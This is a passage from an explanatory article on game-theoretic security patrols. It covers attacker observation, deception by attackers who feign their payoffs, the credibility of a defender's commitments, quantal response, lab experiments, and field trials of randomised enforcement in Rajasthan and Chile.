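Each extra percentage point of visibility thus raises the defender's payoff by a hundredth of a point, with no change in the patrol. This figure assumes that an attacker who sees nothing plays the Nash mix. But an attacker who correctly expects coverage of two thirds is indifferent between the targets, and could just as well strike target 1 every time, which gives the defender −1, or target 2 every time, which gives −4. The defender can predict the choice of an attacker who sees the odds, at least after adjusting coverage slightly to break the tie, but has much less basis for predicting the choice of one who sees nothing.

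When patrols can't skip a target, the defender's best choice may depend on *p*, the chance that the attacker observes the patrols, though even a small *p* can be enough to decide it. In the four-target example, the defender loses 0.5 points by wrongly assuming an observant attacker and 11.5 by wrongly assuming a blind one. Taking route A half the time is therefore better than taking it every day whenever 11.5*p* exceeds 0.5(1 − *p*), which happens when *p* is above 1 in 24.

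Games without that structure require more computation. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr, 2011) gives an algorithm that alternates between a program for Nash equilibria and one for Stackelberg commitments.

### Learning the odds from a few days' watching

Real surveillance probably falls between these extremes. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist training manual as evidence that attackers gather much of their information from public sources. Such sources may reveal a building's layout but not how often dogs patrol it, which an attacker has to learn by watching and counting patrols.

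Suppose an attacker in the two-target game watches for five days, takes the observed frequencies at face value and strikes the target that looks better. This attacker strikes target 2 if the patrol was at target 1 on four or five of those days. With true coverage of two thirds at target 1, that happens by chance 46% of the time, and the defender's average payoff falls to −2.38, which is worse than in simultaneous play. The defender can do better by guarding target 1 less, which makes the attacker less likely to see such a run and strike target 2.

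| Days the attacker watches | Defender's average with coverage of 2/3 at target 1 | Best coverage of target 1 | Defender's average with the best coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.38 | 0.48 | −1.78 |
| 20 | −2.44 | 0.52 | −1.58 |
| 100 | −2.56 | 0.57 | −1.35 |
| No limit | −1 | 2/3 | −1 |

Longer surveillance doesn't help a defender who stays at exactly two thirds, because the attacker's estimate is still about equally likely to fall above or below that figure. The tie-breaking rule is harmless when the attacker knows the odds exactly, but here it hides the margin the defender needs. A shift of one percentage point is enough against perfect surveillance, but the defender needs almost ten points against an attacker who has watched for 100 days, and almost twice that against one who has watched for five.

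The margin also gives the attacker a reason to watch. At coverage of two thirds, the attacker expects a payoff of 4/3 from either target, so learning the odds doesn't help. At coverage of 0.57, the expected payoff is 1.72 from target 1 and 1.14 from target 2. An attacker who would otherwise toss a coin gains 0.29 on average by finding out which target is better, and will watch if the effort reduces the payoff by less than that. A defender who wants to steer the attacker therefore has to make the difference between the targets large enough to make watching worthwhile.

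*Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal against Diligent Attackers* (Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia, 2014) proves that in zero-sum games a defender loses little by planning as if the attacker knew the coverage probabilities exactly, even when surveillance is limited. An attacker who watches for long enough can estimate every target's coverage fairly well and choose a nearly optimal target. Under any patrol plan, the best target gives the attacker at least the minimax payoff, so no plan can push a reasonably diligent attacker far below that level. The ordinary minimax plan already prevents every attacker from exceeding it.

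In the zero-sum version of the two-target game, a defender with coverage of two thirds loses 1.33 on average, whatever the attacker has seen. Against an attacker who watches for five days, the best coverage is about 0.72, which reduces the loss to 1.30. Ignoring the limits of surveillance therefore adds only 0.03 to the defender's loss, compared with 0.6 in the original game. But this reassurance applies to zero-sum games, where commitment gains the defender nothing anyway. A defender who hopes to gain by steering the attacker has to consider how accurately the attacker can estimate coverage from what they have seen.

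Other researchers look for patrols that still work when attackers observe them poorly. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* (2011) shows that earlier methods perform badly when attackers misperceive the patrol probabilities or patrols deviate from them, and presents an algorithm, RECON, that accounts for both. Pita et al. (2010) modeled how people misjudge probabilities after seeing little, and tested the resulting patrols against human players.

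### When secrecy beats being watched

The best commitment gives the defender at least as much as any Nash equilibrium, so hiding the odds can't help against an attacker who would otherwise play the equilibrium. It can help against one whose habits the defender knows. Suppose that attackers who can't see the odds in the two-target game strike target 1 with some fixed probability, and the defender has learned what it is:

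| Unseeing attacker strikes target 1 | Best secret patrol | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | always at target 2 | 0 |
| 25% of the time | always at target 2 | −0.75 |
| 50% of the time | always at target 2 | −1.5 |
| Two thirds of the time | any | −2 |
| 90% of the time | always at target 1 | −0.6 |
| Always | always at target 1 | 0 |

If attackers can see the patrol odds, the defender gets −1. Secrecy is better if attackers strike target 1 less than a third of the time or more than five sixths of the time, and visibility is better in between. Even an attacker who picks a target by coin toss is worse for the defender than one who knows the odds. Secrecy also carries a risk, because an attacker who discovers the patrol will go to the other target, and the defender will lose 3 or 6. A police force that has watched burglars return to the same streets for years might reasonably take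 that risk, but an airport that has never been attacked has no record of attackers' habits to rely on.

A defender can also reveal part of the truth. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Xu, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) studies leaders who commit both to the odds of each guard assignment and to a rule for sending signals about the assignment drawn each day. Suppose a depot has a guard inside on one day in three, chosen at random. A thief gains 1 if there is no guard, loses 1 if there is, and gets 0 by staying away. A thief who knows only the odds gains 1/3 on average by trying, so he always tries, and the depot loses its goods on two days out of three.

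Now the depot installs a warning light and announces that it will be on whenever a guard is inside and on half of the other days. When the light is on, the chance of a guard is one half, and the thief expects no gain from trying. (Lighting it slightly less often on unguarded days would make staying away strictly better.) When the light is off, the thief knows that the depot is empty and robs it. Thefts fall from two days in three to one in three, with the same guard working the same hours.

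## What if the defender misjudges the attacker or cannot keep to the plan?

To steer the attacker, a defender has to make one target slightly more attractive than the rest. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* that fixed patrol routes can make this impossible. The payoff that a scheduling program calculates is then higher than the defender can count on.

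Their main example has four targets and one patrol. The payoffs appear in a shorter version of the work, *Inducible Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018):

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: covered / uncovered | 0 / −1 | 0 / −0.5 | 0 / −2 | 0 / −2 |
| Attacker: covered / uncovered | −4 / 2 | −2 / 1 | −4 / 2 | −4 / 2 |

Route A covers targets 1 and 2, route B covers target 3, route C covers target 4, and route D covers targets 2, 3 and 4. If the patrol takes routes A, B and C a third of the time each, every target has coverage of one third and the attacker's expected payoff is 0 at every target. If the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour, the attacker strikes target 2 and the defender's expected payoff is −1/3.

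No mixture of the four routes makes target 2 the attacker's only best choice. Only route A covers target 2, and it also covers target 1. Taking it less often raises the attacker's payoff twice as much at target 1 as at target 2, while taking it more often leaves less cover for targets 3 and 4. With a small adjustment, the defender can secure at most about −2/3, by taking route A slightly less often and drawing the attack to target 1.

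The defender can do better by splitting the time evenly between routes A and D and then shifting a tiny amount from A to D. With this patrol, the attacker strictly prefers target 1 and the defender gets almost exactly −1/2.

Guo and colleagues define a patrol's utility guarantee as the payoff the defender can approach by making small adjustments to the patrol, however the attacker breaks ties. They propose choosing the patrol with the highest guarantee, which they call the inducible Stackelberg equilibrium. To find it, the defender first solves one linear program per target to check whether any patrol can make that target the attacker's only best choice. The defender then runs the usual programs on the targets that pass. Targets that the attacker can never tell apart need a small extra step. The calculation takes about as long as the standard one.

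The payoff the standard solution reports can exceed the guaranteed payoff by much more than in the first example. In another of their games, one patrol covers either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. The defender would gain 100 from stopping an attack on target 2, and the standard solution splits the patrol evenly between the two options and reports a payoff of 50. But as the split changes, the attacker's preference switches from target 3 to target 1. The attacker never strictly prefers target 2, and the guaranteed payoff is 0. The highest payoff the defender can guarantee is about 8.8, from a patrol that draws the attack to target 4.

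None of this can happen if the subset property holds and the target that the defender wants attacked has some cover, because the defender can then reduce cover at that target alone. Airport teams are therefore safe, but air marshals and boats on fixed routes may not be. In simulations with 400 to 800 targets, three or five patrols and random payoffs, Guo and colleagues found that the reported payoff exceeded the guarantee in 18% to 38% of games, depending on the settings. In 4% to 14% of games, another patrol plan had a better guarantee. Even when the chosen plan is right, an agency that relies on an overstated payoff may buy too few patrols.

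### Not knowing what the attacker wants

Wrong estimates of the attacker's payoffs can do more damage than ties. In the two-target game, the attacker gains 4 and the defender loses 3 if target 1 is hit while unguarded. For target 2, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 6. The defender guards target 1 two thirds of the time and expects a payoff of −1. If the attacker actually values target 2 at 2.2, attacking it yields 1.47 on average, compared with 1.33 for target 1. The attacker therefore switches to target 2, and the defender's expected payoff falls to −4.

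A defender who can put bounds on the attacker's payoffs can allow for such errors. Suppose target 2 is worth between 1.5 and 2.5 to the attacker. Covering target 1 just under 0.62 of the time keeps it the more attractive target across that range, and the defender gets about −1.15. A defender who knows nothing about the attacker can still use the maximin strategy, which here guards target 1 one third of the time and gives −2 whichever target the attacker chooses. Simultaneous play gives the same payoff, so in this game such a defender gains nothing from commitment.

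Bayesian security games suit a defender who can list the possible kinds of attacker, called types, and estimate how common each one is. Suppose 90% of attackers value the targets at 4 and 2, as before, and 10% value both at 4. The second type finds the targets equally attractive under an even split. The defender has to choose one patrol for both:

| First type strikes | Second type strikes | Best coverage of target 1 | Defender's average |
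|---|---|---|---|
| target 1 | target 1 | 1/2 | −1.5 |
| target 1 | target 2 | 2/3 | −1.3 |
| target 2 | target 1 | impossible | none |
| target 2 | target 2 | 2/3 | −4 |

The defender does best by accepting bad results against the rarer type. If that type made up 20% of attackers, coverage of two thirds would average −1.6 and the even split would be better. The best patrol changes abruptly when the share passes one in six, so a modest error in the estimated shares can matter a lot. Unlike with a single type, the best patrol also depends on the defender's own losses. If the defender lost only 1.5 from a hit on target 2, coverage of two thirds would stay best until the second type made up two thirds of attackers.

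Each row of the table needs its own linear program, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of attacker types. With five targets, ten types give about 9.8 million rows, and 50 types give about 9 × 10<sup>34</sup>. The general problem is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast in every case.

Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2008), in *Playing Games for Security*, avoid listing the combinations. Their algorithm, DOBSS, was the core of the scheduling program at Los Angeles airport. It puts all the types into one optimization problem with yes-or-no variables. Let x<sub>i</sub> be the probability of the defender's allocation *i*, and p<sub>k</sub> the share of type *k*. The variable q<sub>kj</sub> is 1 if type *k* strikes target *j* and 0 otherwise, and a<sub>k</sub> is the best average payoff available to type *k*. The program is:

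- maximize Σ<sub>k</sub> p<sub>k</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> x<sub>i</sub> q<sub>kj</sub> u<sub>d</sub><sup>k</sup>(i, j)
- subject to 0 ≤ a<sub>k</sub> − Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> u<sub>a</sub><sup>k</sup>(i, j) ≤ M(1 − q<sub>kj</sub>) for every type *k* and target *j*
- with the x<sub>i</sub> forming a probability distribution and each type choosing exactly one target.

Here u<sub>d</sub><sup>k</sup> and u<sub>a</sub><sup>k</sup> are the defender's and attacker's payoffs when the attacker is of type *k*, and M is a large number. The left half of the constraint makes a<sub>k</sub> at least as high as type *k*'s payoff from any target. The right half has no effect on targets that type *k* does not attack, but at the chosen target its upper bound is zero, so that target must be a best response. A change of variables then removes the products of x<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>kj</sub>, leaving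 a mixed-integer linear program that standard software can solve.

With ten types and five targets, DOBSS needs only 50 yes-or-no variables, but the software may still have to search through very many combinations of their values. In *A Unified Method for Handling Discrete and Continuous Uncertainty*, Yin and Tambe (2012) found that DOBSS could not solve random games with 50 types and five actions per player within an hour. Their algorithm, HUNTER, assigns targets to one type at a time and drops a partial assignment as soon as an upper bound shows that it can't beat the best patrol found so far. HUNTER took 18 seconds with 50 types and 19 minutes with 200.

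### Attackers who pretend

A defender could learn the attacker's payoffs, instead of guessing them, by trying different patrols and observing where the attacks fall. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* that an attacker can exploit this by acting as if they had different preferences.

Suppose the attacker in the two-target game behaves throughout as if the targets were worth 3 and 6, the amounts the defender stands to lose. The defender concludes that the game is zero-sum and guards target 1 only a third of the time. An attacker who really had those payoffs would then find the two targets equally good, so striking target 1 doesn't reveal the deception.

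| | Coverage of target 1 | Attacker's true average | Defender's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker | 2/3 | 1.33 | −1 |
| Attacker who feigns payoffs of 3 and 6 | 1/3 | 2.67 | −2 |

The pretence doubles the attacker's payoff and eliminates the defender's gain from commitment. Exaggerating further would backfire. If the attacker behaved as if target 2 were worth 60, the defender would guard it on 20 days out of 21, and the attacker would still have to strike it to keep up the pretence.

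Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker who can imitate any payoffs can always do best by leading the defender to play a maximin strategy, which the defender could have calculated without observing the attacker. The result assumes that the attacker keeps imitating the same payoffs after the defender has finished learning, and it does not count either side's gains or losses during the learning. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) extends the analysis from security games to general Stackelberg games.

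The defender can respond by committing to a policy, a rule that fixes in advance which patrol to use for each conclusion it might reach about the attacker. Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, give an example with two conservation areas and one patrol. The defender gains 1 for catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 for catching one in area 2, and loses 1 for missing one in either area. Type A poachers gain 3 from area 1 and 1/3 from area 2, type B poachers gain 1 from either, and both types lose 1 if caught. The types are equally common.

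If the defender knows the poacher is type A, it should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which leaves the poacher with an average payoff of 0. Against type B, the defender should split patrols evenly. Type A therefore imitates type B, so the defender splits patrols evenly and type A earns an average of 1 in area 1.

| | Defender against type A | Defender against type B | Defender's average |
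|---|---|---|---|
| Both types are honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Type A imitates type B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One patrol for both types (even split) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy that steers type B to area 2 | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

The policy in the last row hardly changes the patrols. When the defender concludes that the poacher is type B, it moves a little patrol time from area 2 to area 1, so that a real type B strictly prefers area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must then go there too, and loses a third of a point on average. He does better by acting as type A, and the defender recovers almost all of what the deception had taken from it. In this example, favourable tie-breaking had made the deception worthwhile.

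Finding the defender's best policy is computationally hard in general Stackelberg games. For security games with a finite list of attacker types, Gan and colleagues give a fast algorithm. For each type, they take the ratio of the defender's payoff to the payoff the defender would get if the attacker were honest, and the algorithm finds a policy that maximizes the smallest of these ratios. No type gains by lying under this policy.

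If the list is infinite or unknown, they suggest a rule modelled on quantal response. The defender randomly chooses which of the equally attractive targets to steer the attacker towards, favouring those where an attack does less harm. The choice doesn't matter to an honest attacker, but it does to an impostor, so lying becomes less profitable, though the rule may not stop it. In the two-target game, an attacker who feigns payoffs of 3 and 6 would have to strike each target half the time, for an average of 1.67, which is still more than the 1.33 from honesty.

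In simulations where attackers could imitate other types, ignoring this deception usually reduced the defender's payoff only slightly. The losses became large when the simulations included a type whose payoffs made the game zero-sum, because all the other types could then gain by imitating it. A defender can seldom rule that type out, since many attackers want whatever hurts the defender most.

Observing attacks under a single patrol plan may not reveal an attacker's values, even if the attacker is not trying to deceive the defender. Suppose the defender splits coverage evenly between the two targets, and the attacker follows the usual form of quantal response, in which the odds of attacking each target depend on the difference between their average payoffs. An attacker who values the targets at 4 and 2 and one who values them at 3 and 1 both average one point more at target 1, so they behave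 identically while the patrol stays the same. Yet the best coverage of target 1 against a fully rational attacker is two thirds for the first pair of values and three quarters for the second. The defender could tell the two attackers apart by raising coverage of target 1 to 0.7, because the first would then favour target 2 and the second would still favour target 1.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) proves that in some games no amount of data from one fixed strategy is enough to find a nearly optimal commitment. The paper's algorithm chooses the strategies that reveal most about the follower's payoffs. After *K* observations, the leader's shortfall from the best commitment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*K*, so halving it takes about four times as much data. The paper also proves that no method can improve on that rate in the hardest cases, apart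 from logarithmic factors.

Their guarantee depends on the attacker responding according to its true payoffs. Varying the patrol doesn't expose an attacker who consistently imitates another type, because that attacker responds to every patrol as the other type would. A defender who expects to face the same well-informed opponent for years therefore needs a policy against deception as well as good data. Active learning is safer against many unconnected poachers, because none of them gains much by misleading the rangers.

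### Keeping the promise

A defender who isn't bound by the announced odds has a reason to deviate from them. In the two-target game, guarding target 1 every day would cut the average loss there from 1 to 0. An attacker who expects this will play as if the game were simultaneous, which gives the defender a payoff of −2.

Repeating the game can make the defender's promise believable. Suppose attackers check the patrol record every three months. They strike target 1 as long as the record fits the announced odds, and return to simultaneous play for good once it doesn't. A defender who cheats for one quarter gains 1 point per attack then and loses 1 point per attack in every later quarter. If the defender weights each quarter by a factor *δ* relative to the one before, the later losses add up to *δ* + *δ*² + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*). When *δ* is at least one half, this sum is at least 1, so the defender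 gains nothing overall by cheating.

A permanent police force should easily meet that condition, but a unit that guards a single summit has no payoffs in later quarters to protect. The threshold also depends on the game. In the earlier four-target example with two fixed routes, the defender gets 9.5 from keeping the promise, 10 from cheating and −2 after losing the attacker's trust, so it should keep the promise for any *δ* above 1/24.

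Cheating on a randomized plan is harder to detect than cheating on a fixed one, because any single day at target 1 is consistent with the odds. A defender who never leaves target 1 will still be found out soon, since one who covered it two thirds of the time would spend thirty days in a row there only about once in 190,000 tries. But an observer would need roughly 800 days to distinguish 70% coverage from two thirds with reasonable confidence. Repetition therefore prevents large deviations much better than small ones.

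Reputation matters because the attacker may not know whether the defender will follow the lottery or secretly stay at target 1. If the announced coverage of target 1 is exactly two thirds, any suspicion of cheating makes the attacker switch to target 2. If it is 0.6, the attacker keeps striking target 1 as long as they think the probability of cheating is below one sixth, because the expected coverage is then still below two thirds. This margin lowers the defender's payoff from −1 to −1.2. An opportunistic defender may then follow the lottery too, to keep suspicion low in the future.

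Neither mechanism works if attackers strike once and never pass on what they saw, or if nobody outside the agency can see the patrols. The defender then needs some other proof of the odds, like von Stengel's roulette wheel. An agency could come close to this by letting a computer draw the roster, forbidding commanders to override it and publishing old rosters.

### Patrols that don't happen

Crews also miss their posts for innocent reasons, such as an arrest, an emergency or a broken engine. Suppose such events take the patrol off duty on 10% of the days it has a given assignment, and the attacker learns the coverage that actually results. The outcome depends heavily on where the diversions happen:

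| Diversions | Attacker strikes | Defender's average with the original plan | Best planned coverage of target 1 | Defender's average with the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | target 1 | −1 | 0.67 | −1 |
| 10% at both targets | target 1 | −1.2 | 0.70 | −1.10 |
| 10% at target 1 only | target 1 | −1.2 | 0.71 | −1.07 |
| 10% at target 2 only | target 2 | −4.2 | 0.66 | −1.03 |

Diversions at target 1 reduce the defender's cover at the target under attack. Diversions at target 2 are much worse because they lead the attacker to choose target 2, where an attack does more damage. They are also the easiest to correct if the defender knows about them, since moving about one percentage point of planned coverage from target 1 to target 2 restores nearly the whole payoff. Good records of where crews get called away could therefore help an agency more than an extra patrol.

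When the errors are unpredictable, the defender can plan for the worst case or for the average. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* presents RECON, an algorithm for the worst case. The defender sets a maximum error for each target's coverage and for the attacker's observation of it, and RECON finds the patrol with the best payoff under the most harmful combination of errors within those limits.

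Yin and Tambe take the second approach. They draw random samples of the errors and build each sample into the payoffs as if it were a separate type of attacker. HUNTER can then solve the result as a Bayesian game. The number of types this creates is one reason they needed an algorithm that could handle so many. They tested it on 30 random games with five targets, one patrol and errors of up to ten percentage points. With 100 samples, HUNTER's patrols had a higher average payoff than RECON's in every game. The average gain was 0.8 points, compared with an average payoff of −5.1 for RECON, and individual payoffs ranged from −100 to 100. Because RECON isn't designed to maximize average payoff, the comparison gives little guidance on which patrol an agency should prefer if it fears a rare disaster.

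Both methods treat an error as a change in coverage at a particular target. But on a timed route, one delay can disrupt the rest of the shift, as it did for officers on Los Angeles trains who stopped to deal with an incident and missed their next connection.

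## How do people respond to randomised enforcement?

Most of the models so far assume an attacker who always strikes the target with the highest expected payoff. Under quantal response, the model of imperfect choice introduced earlier, the attacker instead strikes target *t* with probability

q<sub>t</sub> = exp(λU<sub>a</sub>(t)) / Σ<sub>s</sub> exp(λU<sub>a</sub>(s)),

where U<sub>a</sub>(t) is the attacker's expected payoff at target *t*, given its coverage, and the sum runs over all targets. The parameter λ measures how closely the attacker follows expected payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker picks a target at random, and as λ grows the choice approaches a best response. Each extra point of expected payoff multiplies the odds of an attack by e<sup>λ</sup>, which is about 1.6 when λ is 0.5 and about 22,000 when λ is 10.

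Suppose the two-target game gains a third target, which is worth 1 to the attacker and costs the defender 10 if it is hit while unguarded. A fully rational attacker can average 4/3 at the other two targets and so never strikes target 3. The best commitment therefore leaves it unguarded and covers target 1 just under two thirds of the time:

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Defender's average |
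|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 66% | 34% | 0% | |
| Attacker's average | 1.36 | 1.32 | 1.00 | |
| Attacks if λ = 0.5 | 35.5% | 34.8% | 29.7% | −4.71 |
| Attacks if λ = 10 | 58.9% | 39.5% | 1.6% | −2.33 |
| Attacks if fully rational | 100% | 0% | 0% | −1.02 |

At λ = 10 the attacker almost never makes a large mistake, but often confuses the two targets that are nearly tied. The defender can fix this by widening the gap between them. At λ = 0.5 the attacker hits the unguarded third target almost as often as the others, so the defender should put most of the patrol there:

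| Coverage of targets 1, 2 and 3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 10 | Fully rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66%, 34%, 0% | −4.71 | −2.33 | −1.02 |
| 60%, 40%, 0% | −4.51 | −1.26 | −1.20 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | −3.20 | −2.70 | −2.70 |

When the attacker is modelled with quantal response, the defender's own losses affect the whole patrol, whereas against a fully rational attacker they only break ties. The Coast Guard's port scheduling system uses quantal response for this reason.

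A variant from 2013, called subjective utility quantal response, replaces λU<sub>a</sub>(t) with a weighted sum:

w<sub>1</sub>c<sub>t</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>a</sub><sup>u</sup>(t) + w<sub>3</sub>U<sub>a</sub><sup>c</sup>(t).

Researchers estimate the three weights from past attacks, and expect w<sub>1</sub>, the weight on coverage, to be negative. In the original formula, ten percentage points of extra coverage lower the attacker's average payoff by 0.4 at target 1 but by only 0.1 at target 3, where less is at stake. In the variant, the same increase reduces the odds of an attack by the same factor at both targets. The variant suits people who consider the guards and the prize separately instead of multiplying one by the other. Several models of poachers build on it.

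### Pirates and treasure

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, tested patrols on engineering students at the University of Southern California. In the game, three pirates guarded eight doors, modelled on the terminals at Los Angeles airport, and each student chose one door to rob. Students started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. They always knew both sides' payoffs. Some got no information about where the pirates stood, some saw the pirates' positions in 5 or 20 earlier rounds, and some saw the exact probability of a pirate at each door.

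The researchers compared the standard Stackelberg patrol, calculated by DOBSS, with an even lottery, a maximin patrol and several versions of COBRA, a new method that allows for human behaviour in two ways. First, it assumes that an attacker may choose any door whose expected payoff is within 2.5 points of the best, and the patrol is designed for the choice among these that hurts the defender most. Second, it assumes that attackers' beliefs about coverage lie between the true probabilities and an even spread over all doors, with a parameter, α, setting the weight on the even spread.

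For one of the four sets of payoffs, the table shows how often students chose a door that gave the defender at least the payoff the patrol was designed to secure:

| Patrol | Payoff it was designed to secure | No observation | 5 rounds | 20 rounds | Exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Stackelberg | 0.39 | 20% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| COBRA with α fixed at 0.37 | −0.30 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 87.5% | 95% |
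| Maximin | −1.63 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Even when students knew the exact probabilities, they did not choose the door that the standard theory predicts. The standard patrol scored an average of −2.19 against them, compared with −0.33 for COBRA. Even the maximin patrol did better than the standard one.

This was a hard test for the standard patrol because the researchers had chosen payoffs so that small departures from the predicted response would hurt the defender badly. In another set, where the worst departures were less harmful, the standard patrol significantly beat all the others when students knew the exact probabilities. A version of COBRA with a different α later did slightly better, averaging −1.35 against −1.50. The fourth set was zero-sum, so the standard and maximin patrols were identical, and any mistake by the attacker could only help the defender.

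Students who saw nothing tended to choose as if every door were equally well guarded. COBRA therefore concentrated the pirates on the few doors that would look most attractive to someone who believed this. With one set of payoffs, the defender averaged 0.7, compared with −1.46 for a version that assumed students knew the true probabilities. The defender's average was positive only when students saw nothing and COBRA assumed they would choose as if the doors were equally guarded.

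Pita and colleagues liken the condition without observation to simultaneous play, but that condition does not give the Nash payoff needed to calculate the gain from commitment. The students were guessing rather than playing equilibrium strategies, and the defender did well because it predicted their guesses. The result is closer to the earlier case of a police force that knows burglars' habits and benefits from secrecy.

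The experiments give clearer support for weighting random patrols by the value of the targets. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) briefly describes them and reports that weighted random schedules of the kind used at Los Angeles airport earned more than uniformly random ones in every condition tested, often by a large margin. Students had the same information about both kinds of patrol.

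### Modelling mistakes or limiting their cost

*Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2011) tested patrols based on two models of human choice, quantal response and prospect theory. Prospect theory describes how people distort probabilities and weigh losses against gains. The games again had three guards and eight places to attack. Quantal response became the leading approach. Its parameter λ was estimated at 0.76, so one extra point of expected payoff roughly doubles the odds of an attack.

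A year later Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, challenged it with a method that doesn't predict mistakes at all. MATCH limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker makes one. If *q* is the attacker's best target, then for any other target *t* that is not fully covered, the patrol must satisfy

U<sub>d</sub>(q) − U<sub>d</sub>(t) ≤ β × (U<sub>a</sub>(q) − U<sub>a</sub>(t)).

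With β = 1, an attacker's mistake can't reduce the defender's payoff by more than it reduces the attacker's. In the three-target game, coverage is then roughly 20%, 30% and 50%. An attacker who strikes target 2 instead of target 1 gives up 1.8 points, and the defender loses an extra 1.8. The patrol averages −2.40 against a fully rational attacker and −3.24 against an erratic one with λ = 0.5. It does almost as well against the erratic attacker as the patrol designed for that attacker, and better than that patrol against the rational one.

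The researchers recruited 363 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Together they played 8,823 games. Each person received $1.50 plus a bonus of 15 cents per net point in a random sample of their games. Before choosing a gate to attack, they saw both sides' payoffs and the exact probability of a guard at each gate. Two of the games had an obviously best gate, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who missed it.

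| | MATCH significantly better | No significant difference | Quantal response significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets of payoffs from Yang and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 new sets of payoffs | 42 | 52 | 6 |

Quantal response also predicted the attacks poorly. A statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 new games. The λ of 0.75 used for those games may have been wrong, so the researchers estimated a separate value for each of 15 games and ran them again with 41 people. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that an agency can't safely reuse a value of λ from one setting in another. MATCH still did significantly better than quantal response in eight of the 15 games, with no significant difference in the other seven. However, the researchers had picked all 15 from the games in which MATCH had already done better, so this result is weak evidence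 about games in general.

In 2013, the developers of the subjective-utility variant reported that patrols based on it beat MATCH in experiments that included online workers and security intelligence experts. The experts chose more rationally than the online workers, but patrols that allowed for mistakes still did better against the experts than patrols that assumed perfect rationality.

These players faced each patrol once, whereas real offenders can try again. In 2015, Debarun Kar and co-workers ran repeated games in which the same online players, acting as poachers, returned over several weeks to face new patrols. Players favoured places similar to those where they had succeeded and avoided places similar to those where they had been caught. Models that left out these experiences performed poorly for the defender, especially in the early rounds, when there were few past attacks to learn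 from. The researchers' model, SHARP, included past successes and failures and did better.

### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

Two field experiments, neither of which used security-game software, tested whether offenders learn and exploit a predictable pattern of enforcement. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with the police in the Indian state of Rajasthan, where checks for drunk driving had been almost unknown. In 2010 and 2011 they randomly assigned 223 police stations to three groups. At 75 stations, officers set up evening checkpoints at the place where the local police chief expected to catch the most drunk drivers, on the best day of the week where possible. At another 72, the checkpoint moved at random among the three best places, on random days. The other 76 had no campaign. Stations in the first two groups held one to three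 checkpoints a week for one to three months.

The researchers measured accidents across each station's whole area, so drivers who merely switched roads would still show up in the figures. During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% in the treated areas as a whole. (The paper's abstract attributes these two figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its text and tables give them for both kinds together.)

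| | Change in night accidents | Change in night deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating checkpoints | −35% | −36% |
| Fixed checkpoints | −8% | −22% |

The reductions for fixed checkpoints are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two methods is significant for accidents but not for deaths, which were too rare for a precise comparison.

Drivers seem to have learned which road to avoid when checkpoints stayed at the same site. At fixed sites, each additional checkpoint per week reduced the number of drunk drivers caught per night by about 0.5, compared with an overall average of 1.3, and the number caught also fell as the weeks passed. At rotating sites, the number caught hardly changed.

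After the campaign, the police held one more checkpoint in each area, on the second-best road. Compared with areas that had no campaign, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers in areas with rotating checkpoints and 32% fewer in areas with fixed checkpoints, where they had never checked that road before. The 32% estimate is imprecise, but it gives no sign that drivers had moved to the second road. Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which drivers who meet a checkpoint on the first road also expect one on the second, but are more willing to try the third.

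The trial doesn't separate unpredictability from geographical spread. Rotating checkpoints covered three roads and fixed ones covered one, so a published timetable that visited all three roads might have achieved part of the reduction.

### Illegal fish in Chile

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, varied predictability more directly. Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular and overfished species, every September while it reproduces. Fish vendors travel in groups, called circuits, that set up in different street markets on different days. In 2015 the national fisheries agency inspected 83 randomly chosen circuits and left 23 uninspected. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

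Inspectors visited 39 of the circuits on a predictable schedule, such as every Monday and Wednesday at nine. For the other 44, the researchers varied the day at random while keeping the number of visits per week the same. They then sent shoppers trained to look like ordinary customers to try to buy hake.

| Inspections | Change in the share of stalls selling hake, relative to uninspected circuits |
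|---|---|
| Predictable | −6 percentage points |
| Unpredictable | −19 percentage points |
| Twice a week | −7 percentage points |
| Once a week | −16 percentage points |

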